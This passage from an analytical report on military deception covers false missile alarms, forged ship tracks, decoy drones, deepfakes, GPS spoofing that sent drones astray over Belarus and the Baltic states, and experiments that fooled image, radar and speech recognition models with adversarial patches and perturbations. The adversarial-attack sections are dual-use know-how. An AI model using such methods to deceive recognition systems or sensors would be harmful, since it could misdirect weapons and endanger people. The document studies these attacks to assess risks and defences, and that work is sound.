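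The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a satellite picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds and the warning computer treated it as missile launches. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge that night at a bunker outside Moscow that received the satellite warnings, and relations with the West were tense because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov judged the warning false, and no retaliation followed. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* gives two of the reasons for doubt: a real American attack would have been massive, but the monitors showed only five missiles, and Soviet ground radars detected nothing. Investigators later found the cause, and engineers rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

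An adversary would find the radar check much harder to defeat than the test of size. The false attack of 1979 was massive, so it would have passed the test of size, and anyone forging an attack can make it as big as the defender expects. The radar check is harder to defeat because it relies on a different physical effect from the satellite's. The satellite detects the glare of a launch and the radar detects an object above the horizon, so sunlight on a cloud can mislead only the satellite. However, the radar cannot confirm or refute a launch until a real missile would have risen into view.

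After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another false alert was possible but that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less confident, arguing that officials might have reacted more drastically if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been worse. The record gives Brown's optimism little support. There was one alarm in 1979, three in 1980 and Petrov's in 1983. Even if these were five independent and equally hard tests, a safeguard that failed 45 per cent of the time would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The record may also be biased, because an alarm that ended in nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. Russia Matters notes that how close any of these alarms came to causing a war is still disputed.

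Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. A false signal to one side, whether accidental or planted by an adversary, can thus produce a genuine signal to the other. According to press reports quoted in a document at the National Security Archive, Petrov's superiors first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. Officers who saw this would have had less reason to trust their own doubts the next time.

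### Warships that never left port

In June 2021 somebody forged the Automatic Identification System (AIS) tracks of two warships. Ships use AIS to broadcast their name, position and course, and the broadcasts carry no cryptographic proof of origin. On the night of 18 June, public tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Both ships were tied up in Odesa the whole time, and live harbour webcams showed them there.

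The websites plotted the false positions like any others. No public evidence shows that a navy acted on them. The analyst Bjorn Bergman then searched AIS records and found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from several countries, going back to 2020. He exposed some of them by checking satellite images of the ships' supposed locations. Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks. Unlike satellite-navigation spoofing, this kind of forgery does not require deceiving the ship's own receiver, so the crew may not know about it.

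Five days after the false voyage, HMS Defender actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots, and Britain denied that any had been aimed at the ship. No known evidence connects the two events, but a false track could be dangerous even if most people dismissed it. A Russian commander who believed that the destroyer had approached Sevastopol on the 18th might have seen the real voyage as a second provocation. The webcam was useful because the forger did not control it. Software that combines AIS with other data needs at least one such source, and two tracking websites that take the same feed count as only one source.

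### A false call at Kotlyne

On the night of 5 January 2025, staff at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk did not know who held a trench at the village of Kotlyne that their soldiers were due to occupy the next day. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Maurin, who was serving at the post, pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and starting to search the trench. Maurin concluded that Russian commanders had intercepted the call and sent the soldiers holding the position, apparently with a prisoner, to check.

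This is one man's account of one night, and he has since founded a company that develops decoys. There is no Russian version, and the soldiers might have come out for some other reason. But the timing makes his explanation plausible, and his side could observe the reaction directly, which is rare. It is unknown whether the Russians ever realised the call was false.

If Maurin is right, the Russian commanders responded to an unexpected report by sending someone to look, as most advice on deception would recommend. The Ukrainians still gained, because the check revealed who held the trench. Verification can be worthwhile and still reveal information to the enemy, particularly when it involves moving people or switching on a sensor that the enemy can detect. Maurin adds that his unit later used the same approach to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

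### Decoy drones

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a lens that reflects radar strongly, so a small, cheap aircraft looks much like an armed Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses in large numbers. He cites media reports that decoys made up half of some swarms.

Ukrainian air defences have to treat many of the decoys as threats, which uses up interceptors. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A $500,000 interceptor costs more than 50 decoys. Defenders can identify the unarmed drones from their wreckage, but only after firing.

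Firing at every track can be a deliberate choice, because the defenders know that decoys are coming. If half of the approaching drones are armed and one of them could destroy a power station, shooting at all of them may be sensible even though half of the shots are wasted. The deception works by making armed drones and decoys hard to tell apart, and it doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief about a particular drone. A cheaper interceptor may therefore help more than better judgement by the operator. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so the defender spends less than the attacker even when the target is a decoy. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy to wear down Russian air defences.

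Maurin argues that armies should aim their deceptions at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. He saw people react to a false call, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". A new kind of decoy might fool a classifier until the defenders collect confirmed examples and retrain it, or it might simply use up analysts' attention before they reject it. Both outcomes are plausible, but the radar and economic effects of the Russian decoys do not establish either one.

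### Faked leaders and cloned voices

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video, which also spread on social media, was a deepfake, a synthetic recording of a real person. It was poorly made, with a head that sat oddly on the body and a voice that sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was likely. Zelensky quickly published a genuine video rejecting it, and there are no confirmed reports of soldiers surrendering because of it.

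This fake was poorly made, so the case is a weak guide to what a better one could do. The early warning and fast reply would probably also help against a good fake, as long as the real leader can still reach the troops. Soldiers would be in a much worse position if the forger could also cut communications for an hour.

Fakes may do more harm by making people doubt genuine material than by deceiving them. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* cites a 2023 University College Cork study, which found that some people had begun to dismiss real footage of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes. For the 2026 conflict with Iran, Small Wars Journal (2026) lists fabricated pictures of a damaged US aircraft carrier, the USS Abraham Lincoln, and AI-altered satellite images of US installations. The satellite images are more worrying for military software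 because analysts and recognition models use commercial imagery as evidence. But the journal presents them as propaganda and does not report that they misled a targeting system.

In August 2026 the head of US Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he told a conference in Honolulu that his own staff had played tricks on him with AI-made content that an outsider probably could not have recognised as fake. He also said the government was working to protect its data and systems from the attacks he expects from AI agents. An intelligence official at the same event described an operational picture that draws on dozens or even thousands of data sources and updates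 every 15 minutes. At that pace, staff cannot examine every source by hand. Bradley's remarks show what a senior commander fears, but he did not describe an operation that a fake had misled.

In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in voice and text messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. The Cipher Brief reports that the imitation was convincing and that security teams confirmed only later that Rubio had not sent the messages. The impostor was posing as a diplomat, though, and gave no orders to troops.

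There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of soldiers obeying an order from a cloned voice. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because an army deceived this way would have good reason to keep quiet. In 1943 the British did something similar to German pilots using only fluent German speakers and strong transmitters. The speakers could sound like a German controller, but not necessarily like the one a pilot had flown with for months. Voice cloning removes that limitation, so soldiers can no longer safely treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking.

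## Field observation: false satellite-navigation signals and diverted drones

A civil satellite-navigation receiver accepts a counterfeit signal because it is strong and has the expected form. A German night fighter pilot might have obeyed a British voice in 1943 for much the same reason. The results are easier to observe now, because a drone that has gone off course tends to crash in a field or cross a border where other people can photograph it.

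### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite broadcasts a known pattern together with its own position and the time of sending. The receiver notes when the pattern arrives and multiplies the apparent travel time by the speed of light, c. Leaving aside small errors such as delays in the atmosphere, this gives for satellite number i:

ρᵢ = c × (time received − time sent) = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + c·b

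Here ρᵢ is the measured range, sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position and b is the error in the receiver's clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to every range, so the receiver solves for b along with its position. The three position coordinates and the clock error are four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

The format of ordinary civil signals is public because manufacturers need it to build receivers. The genuine signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them with an imitation, and a receiver will tend to follow the stronger signal. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*, describes much spoofing as a fake signal carrying incorrect timing information.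 A receiver uses signal timing to calculate its distance from each satellite, so false times lead it to compute the wrong position even when it is working correctly.

Extra satellites give a receiver only limited protection against false signals. With seven ranges and four unknowns, the receiver can detect one range that disagrees with the others, but it will detect nothing wrong if an adversary has forged all seven to fit the same false position, as with the three deceived sensors at the port.

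However, outsiders can sometimes detect such a forgery. If all the false signals come from one transmitter, they take the same time to reach a given receiver, and this shared delay becomes part of the clock error b in the equations. Receivers in different places therefore compute the same false position. Airliners broadcast the positions they compute, so researchers can look for these matches in public tracking data. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GPS Spoofing of commercial aircraft in parts of Europe* (2024) describes a Baltic transmitter that made aircraft instruments show the planes flying in a circle far away. One of the laboratory's researchers was confident that the source was Russian.

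A false position causes a drone's autopilot to steer the wrong course. If the false signal places the drone five kilometres east of its planned line, the autopilot steers five kilometres west, until the drone's calculated position is back on the line. The false signal does not change the route or target coordinates stored in the drone's memory.

### Iran in 2011 and New Mexico in 2012

In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that Iran had cut the drone's communications and fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. US military aircraft can use encrypted GPS signals that are much harder to counterfeit, which casts some doubt on the Iranian account, but no public evidence has settled the matter.

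The following June, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a civil drone, a small hovering helicopter, in a staged test at White Sands, New Mexico. The autopilot calculated that the helicopter was climbing and lowered it to compensate, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The test showed that spoofing could move a drone, but not how often it would succeed against an opponent who expected it.

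### Shaheds over Belarus

Evidence on a much larger scale came from Ukraine in 2024, when Russian attack drones began turning up in Belarus, Russia's ally. Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed* gives monthly counts from the Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group: 9 drones in July, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. All but three of the November drones were Shaheds. The true numbers may be higher, since the Belarusian authorities discourage reporting. After a drone crashed in the town of Kalinkavichy in October, they detained a homeowner whose camera had filmed it.

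John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Vakulina that Ukraine was feeding the drones false positions and gradually moving them off course. He suggested that this might explain why they drifted sideways into Belarus instead of turning back towards Russia.

The share of drones that Ukraine listed as "lost", meaning they neither reached a target nor fell to air defences, also rose, from 23 of 105 on the night of 2 October to 50 of 110 on a night two months later. These figures probably overstate spoofing, since drones can also get lost because of jamming or mechanical faults. They come from the defender and cover only two nights. The Belarusian count is narrower and probably more informative. According to President Zelensky, Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones in November, so the 151 that crossed into Belarus were about 6 per cent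 of the total.

Phones provide better evidence that Ukraine was spoofing and not just jamming. Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that placed them in Russia or Belarus, and the General Staff warned that its defences against air attack could disrupt the time and location on phones. A location in the wrong country suggests a counterfeit signal. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Ukraine was broadcasting false positions and that this diverted some Shaheds. Outsiders cannot tell which ones without the drones' navigation logs.

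### The Baltic incidents of 2026

In 2026, drones that Ukraine sent north to attack Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, began to stray. Some came down in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, all NATO members.

Russian interference in the region had grown quickly. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its exclave between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He said they could reach up to 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports his figures and Moscow's general denial that it interferes with European navigation. The count comes from one government agency, but other evidence is consistent with it. Pilots in Lithuania reported 1,022 GPS disruptions in June 2025, against 46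 in June 2024, according to Euronews (2025). C4ISRNET reports that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced Baltic interference to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, both beside known Russian electronic-warfare units.

The first stray Ukrainian drones came down in March, including one that crashed in southern Lithuania on the 23rd. Two days later, another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia and a third came down in Latvia. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński consider Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. After two more drones fell in south-eastern Finland on 29 March, Ukraine apologised and said that Russian electronic warfare had diverted them. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the spring incidents.

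The incident with the largest political consequences came on 7 May, when drones crossed from Russia and struck an oil depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres inside Latvia. The strike damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, according to Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026). Latvian police concluded that two drones had hit the depot, according to BB.LV's *The second drone has been found* (2026), but Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* describes three crossing the border and only one reaching the depot.

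On the day of the incursion, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* blamed Russia and noted that electronic warfare "can alter" the paths of Ukrainian drones, but the armed forces could not yet confirm where the drones that entered Latvia had come from. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed on 10 May that they were Ukrainian. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned the same day over the failure to stop them. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, resigned within days as her coalition collapsed.

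On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO's Baltic patrol shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia after visually confirming the target. NATO told Reuters that the patrol had never before fired a missile in the alliance's defence (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). DW quotes Estonia's military as saying that the incident took place amid heavy Russian electronic warfare, "including GPS spoofing and jamming", but the statement does not explicitly name this as the cause. The next day a drone approaching Vilnius sent Lithuania's lawmakers into an underground shelter and closed the capital's airport. C4ISRNET attributes that alert to Russian interference, but Reuters gives no specific cause.

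The incursions continued after the spring:

- On 8 June a French fighter shot down a drone over Latvia. The Latvian army said it had entered "as a result of Russian electromagnetic warfare", without saying who had launched it, according to Sytas and Laizans (2026), in *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*.
- In August a NATO fighter shot down another over Latvia during a large drone attack on Russia's Leningrad region, as Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* (2026) reports.
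- On the night before 11 November at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states while Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, note that one warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.
- On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into Latvia. The military had not identified its origin, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

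Satellite-navigation interference was widespread that month. A map for 3 November in Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) shows it along almost all of NATO's eastern flank. But a map for one day cannot establish what happened to a particular drone a week or three weeks later.

In most of these cases, air defenders in the Baltic states had a correct radar picture. A real drone, possibly carrying explosives, was coming towards them, and a different kind of sensor would have confirmed it. The difficulty was judging whether anybody intended the drone to be there, which neither radar nor a camera can show. Linas Kojala, who heads a security research centre in Vilnius, warned Reuters of "a risk of an unintended escalation".

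### Deliberate steering or drift

There is good evidence that Russia jams and spoofs navigation signals in the region, although it denies doing so, but much weaker evidence that it intends to send Ukrainian drones into NATO countries.

Sybiha said on 10 May that investigations had "proved" deliberate diversion, and a spokesman for his ministry later told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence to support this, which it has not published. In the same article, a Ukrainian military source said that a "serious" investigation was still under way into how Russia was making the drones veer off. Both statements could be true, since investigators may know that Russia diverted the drones before they know how. Höller seems to go too far in calling Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet of a Russian tactic, because it came without published evidence from a government that owed its allies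 an explanation.

Russia instead claims that the Baltic states enable the attacks. *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a deputy foreign minister saying so. The Baltic governments deny it, and Meduza found no independent confirmation. The claim also fits poorly with NATO fighters shooting the drones down.

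Independent specialists disagree about whether Russia steers Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states. Some who spoke to the British newspaper The Telegraph think that Russia can use false signals to place a drone deeper inside Russia than it is, so that it turns west to correct its course. BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) summarises their argument and reports the analyst Keir Giles's view that the practice costs Moscow nothing and has an enormous effect. Marek Kohv, of Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, is doubtful. He told the BBC's Russian service, in an analysis reprinted as BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), that Russia probably jams more than it spoofs, and that some drones had come down in random places. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* also judges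 claims of systematic redirection "likely exaggerated", noting that only a few of the hundreds of drones sent north had strayed.

Most of the known facts fit both explanations. Under either one, drones would stray on the nights of Ukrainian attacks, because that is when drones are in the air and Russia has most reason to protect its ports. Random crash sites favour drift only somewhat, because a Russian operator who wanted drones across the border might not care where they fell. The small number of strays also favours drift, unless Russia could capture only the least protected drones.

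The record of stray drones is also skewed toward those that flew west. The BBC analysis suggests that some drones may have strayed east and crashed unreported in empty parts of Russia. If interference scattered drones equally in both directions, the public would hear only about those that went west and might reasonably, but wrongly, infer that someone was deliberately sending them there.

Even a small error can take a drone across the border, because the routes run close to Latvia and Estonia. A drone whose heading is two degrees off will be about 17 kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine chose those routes to use NATO territory as a kind of shield against Russian fire. Ukraine denies this and says it picks routes to minimise the danger to its allies.

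Geography also weakens the common view that signals from Kaliningrad steered all the drones. Auvere and south-eastern Finland are both more than 450 kilometres from any point in the exclave. Even that range may not apply to drones, because the regulator's data come from aircraft broadcasts, according to Grosswald's *Russian GPS-Spoofing Infrastructure in Kaliningrad Expands 12X*. Signals of this kind travel roughly in straight lines, so a transmitter near the ground can reach an airliner at 11,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, but a drone at 500 metres from only about 90. Kohv says that the strays were mostly of a type that flies quite low. Transmitters closer to the route are therefore a more likely cause of the northern incidents, and the BBC analysis names several Russian systems that could be responsible. If those systems are there to defend the ports, drones drifting off course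 would be an expected side effect.

The drones that strayed into Lithuania are harder to explain this way. The 23 March drone came down about 350 kilometres from the border of Russia's Pskov region, a long way to drift off course by accident. Sustained spoofing could explain this, and so could a navigation system that failed while the drone kept flying. The BBC analysis did not establish the exact cause.

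Navigation logs from recovered drones, matched with recordings of the signals around them, could settle individual cases. The Telegraph published neither, and official investigators may not have them either. Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case in October without establishing whose drone it was, because the explosion had destroyed too much of it, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). Searchers in Latvia stopped looking for the wreckage of the drone shot down on 8 June (nra.lv's *Latvijā notriektā drona liktenis paliek nezināms; dienesti pārtrauc meklēt atlūzas* (2026)). On the public evidence, drift under interference better explains most of the incidents, but some drones may have been steered deliberately.

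### Did software choose the oil depot?

Random drift does not easily explain two drones hitting the same depot. Modris Kairišs, who leads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, said in May that some long-range drones carry early forms of AI that search for pre-programmed targets, and that the tanks at Rēzekne may have looked like targets in Russia. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Latvian officials had no direct confirmation of this. Just Security raises the similar possibility that jamming forced the drones to rely on onboard software, which mistook one oil terminal for another.

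A day before Kairišs's remarks appeared, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Schifrin and Kopelev in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* that the two drones examined "were found not to be those type of drones". She was answering a question about whether autonomous drones had picked the wrong targets, so her reply counts against Kairišs's remarks. She did not say which two drones she meant, and said the rest was classified. A simpler explanation is that two drones with the same flight plan, passing through the same false signals, could make the same mistake and arrive at the same place.

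Even if Kairišs is right, the camera images had not been tampered with, and the software would have correctly recognised oil tanks, but in the wrong country. A rule that allowed the drone to attack only inside a set area might not have helped, because the drone would have used the same false position to check whether it was inside that area. In the Baltic and Belarusian cases, false or missing navigation data sent machines off their intended course. The cases do not show an adversary fooling a learned model into choosing a target.

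### Defences and how well they have worked

One defence is an antenna that can distinguish signals by direction. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while counterfeit ones often come from a single direction near the horizon. By combining the signals from several antenna elements, a receiver can suppress whatever comes from that direction. C4ISRNET reports that Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry such antennas. Russia fitted its Shaheds with a jam-resistant receiver called Kometa-M, but Hardie told Vakulina that it was better at detecting jamming than spoofing, which is subtler. The rise in drones crossing into Belarus suggests that any protection it gave in late 2024 was incomplete.

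Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure turns and changes in speed, and a computer adds these up to estimate the drone's position. This estimate can expose a crude false signal. In the BBC's example, the onboard instruments place the drone near Pskov while the satellite signal places it near Tver, hundreds of kilometres away, so the drone ignores the satellite signal for a time. But small measurement errors accumulate, so the computer has to allow for a larger disagreement the longer the flight lasts. Latvian specialists quoted by Kyiv Post say that Russian spoofing shifts positions gradually to avoid triggering a correction.

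Cameras can correct the accumulated error. Ukraine's defence ministry says some Ukrainian drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). False radio signals do not affect this comparison, but fog, fresh snow or long stretches of open sea can leave the software with little to match. The method also makes the drone depend on image-recognition software, which an adversary can try to deceive in other ways.

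There appear to be no published figures comparing how often protected and unprotected drones go astray. Many Ukrainian drones reached the ports in 2026, so Russian interference is far from a complete defence, but their arrival does not show which equipment got them there. Mykola Bielieskov, a Ukrainian analyst quoted in The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe*, says Ukraine's drones do not all have the same safeguards, and the newspaper notes that decoys can be easier to spoof. Drones that land in Latvia may therefore not be typical of the fleet, and their continued arrival in November is only weak evidence that the newer defences fail.

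Authentication counters forged signals more directly. Galileo adds authentication codes to its civil navigation data and waits a short time before releasing the key needed to check them, so a forger cannot know the key in time. This protects the content of the message, but the receiver also uses the signal's arrival time to calculate its position, so an adversary who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still be able to distort the measured distances to the satellites. Military GPS encrypts the ranging pattern, which makes it much harder to imitate, but only authorised users have the keys, and rebroadcasting remains a concern.

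Neither system can stop jamming. A receiver that rejects every counterfeit signal may still have no usable genuine one, in which case the drone falls back on its inertial system and its position errors begin to grow. If Kohv is right that Russia mostly jams, perfect authentication would not have kept the drones out of Estonia.

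## Laboratory and field tests: fooling image, radar and speech recognition

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an adversary fooling recognition software into choosing a target in war. The evidence that it could happen comes from experiments, most of them run on a computer, in a laboratory or on a closed road. These experiments show fairly well how trained models fail, but few test whether an adversary could cause the failure outdoors, against a moving sensor, without access to the software.

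### From image files to painted objects

In a digital attack, the researcher changes the numbers in an image file and gives the file straight to the model, so every pixel arrives exactly as calculated. In a physical attack, the adversary must change a real object, often by attaching a printed pattern called a patch, and somebody else's camera takes the picture. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that the pattern must then withstand changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, as well as printing flaws and sensor noise. For example, a patch that is 200 pixels wide in a photograph from 10 metres is only 5 pixels wide from 400 metres, so the details that misled the model are lost.

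*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured how much weaker adversarial patches become when they are printed and photographed. Two object detectors had average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98 on unaltered images. Digital patches lowered these to 0.55 and 0.77, but printed copies lowered them only to 0.88 and 0.93. Printing and photographing the patches therefore removed about four fifths of their effect on the first detector and three quarters on the second. Even effective printed patches tend to weaken as the camera moves away. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, recovered from 60 to 85 per cent as the camera moved back nine metres.

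Other researchers have had more success. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates with printed patches in real scenes. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore 24-centimetre patches that hid them from detectors. However, both papers deal with cameras fairly close to the ground, while a military drone's camera usually points down from much farther away.

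Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches designed to hide cars from a detector that uses overhead images. In digital tests, strips laid around a car worked best, lowering the detector's score by 86 per cent. Outdoors, a patch covering much of the roof worked better than the strips because the camera could see it more consistently, and it lowered the score by roughly 66 to 80 per cent. An adversary who relied on the digital results would have chosen the less effective layout, even with the researchers' full knowledge of the detector.

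### RAND's feasibility study

The most thorough public test built around a military scenario is now several years old. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a US force using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. AI models sift the data, and people review any detections. The enemy wants the models to miss the vehicle.

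The team began with a small image task to find out how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars, ships and dogs. It was right 73 per cent of the time. They then attacked it digitally, varying what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's weights | 8% |
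| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. The attack transferred much better than Mamede and colleagues found on average between detectors of faked faces. One likely reason, raised by the RAND team, is that the small pictures are all rather alike, so an attacker's substitute model ends up close to the original. The attacker could also alter every pixel, which for a distant camera's image would require breaking into the computer network.

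For the physical test, the team drove a Jeep through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed patches against three detection models, with full knowledge of each. Digital patches reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches confused the models at around 100 feet, where a model might mark the Jeep as two separate objects, but stopped working above roughly that height. The test was also difficult for the models because none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

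Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate. They add that hiding a moving vehicle on video is harder than hiding it in one photograph. If a patch succeeded in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for good software to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames show almost the same view, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

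The radar experiment was a simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image by combining echoes collected along an aircraft's path. A corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that returns radar strongly, appears in that image as a bright spot. Adding simulated reflectors to the centres of vehicles cut the model's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but scattering them at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, its average precision returned to 56 per cent. Reflectors are also poor at hiding vehicles because the bright spots attract attention and may prompt a commander to send a camera. An active transmitter could do more by adding false information anywhere in the radar image, but it would deceive human analysts as well. The RAND team therefore regards it as a weakness of radar and left it to specialists.

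Crude distortions fooled speaker-identification software more often than a sophisticated attack did. On Mandarin recordings of 100 people, the software was right 82 per cent of the time. A carefully calculated change, almost inaudible to a listener, reduced this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the calculated attack was designed to fool transcription, not speaker identification. Used for that purpose, it produced a recording that a person hears as "we plan on retreating" but transcription software renders as "continue forward".

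That recording, one of the few items in the study that resemble a false order, worked only as a computer file. When the team played such recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, the added noise ruined the effect. In one radio test, even unaltered speech arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe. A different attack, FAKEBOB, had already achieved 70 to 100 per cent success when played through a loudspeaker, but such tests typically put the loudspeaker beside the microphone in a quiet room.

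The RAND team concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Its argument is strong and concerns cost as much as feasibility. The enemy must learn about the model or build a good substitute, print a very large pattern, guess the camera's height and angle, and also deal with radar and radio interception. A camouflage net or a barn may hide a vehicle for far less money. If the defender discovers the pattern, retraining the model can make the pattern useless. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that their inventors had picked the best examples.

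### Creating an object instead of hiding one

The study examined only false negatives, in which the system misses something real. It left false positives, such as the false missile at the port, for future work because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference.

Some of their objections also apply to false objects, since the signal must still survive distance and noise, and the adversary still benefits from knowing the model. Other objections, such as conspicuousness, apply only to concealment. A huge painted pattern or a bright radar reflector fails to hide anything because people notice it, but an adversary creating a false target wants it noticed.

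The number of frames affects attacks that hide objects differently from attacks that create false ones. If the frames are independent, an attack with a 99 per cent chance of hiding a vehicle in each frame has only about a 37 per cent chance of hiding it for 100 frames in a row. Under the same assumption, an attack with a 1 per cent chance per frame of creating a false missile detection has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 frames. Software can counter this by requiring several detections in a row. Requiring three would cut the chance to about 1 in 10,000. But this helps much less against a steady false signal, which may cause a false detection in every frame.

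In RAND's scenario, people review every detection, so they may catch a false vehicle, but they never see one that the software missed. False positives mainly waste their time. At the port, the officer has 25 seconds for the same kind of review, which also depends on what the officer can see. The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that people can easily recognise many of the tricks that fool image software, but that systems which process data on the sensor may not keep the original image for anyone to check.

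### False walls and missing pedestrians

The best field evidence about false objects comes from driverless cars. Many of them use lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can shine light at the sensor to add points where there is no object, or to overwrite the points from a real one. Until recently, researchers had done this only at short range, against sensors that were stationary or moving at walking pace.

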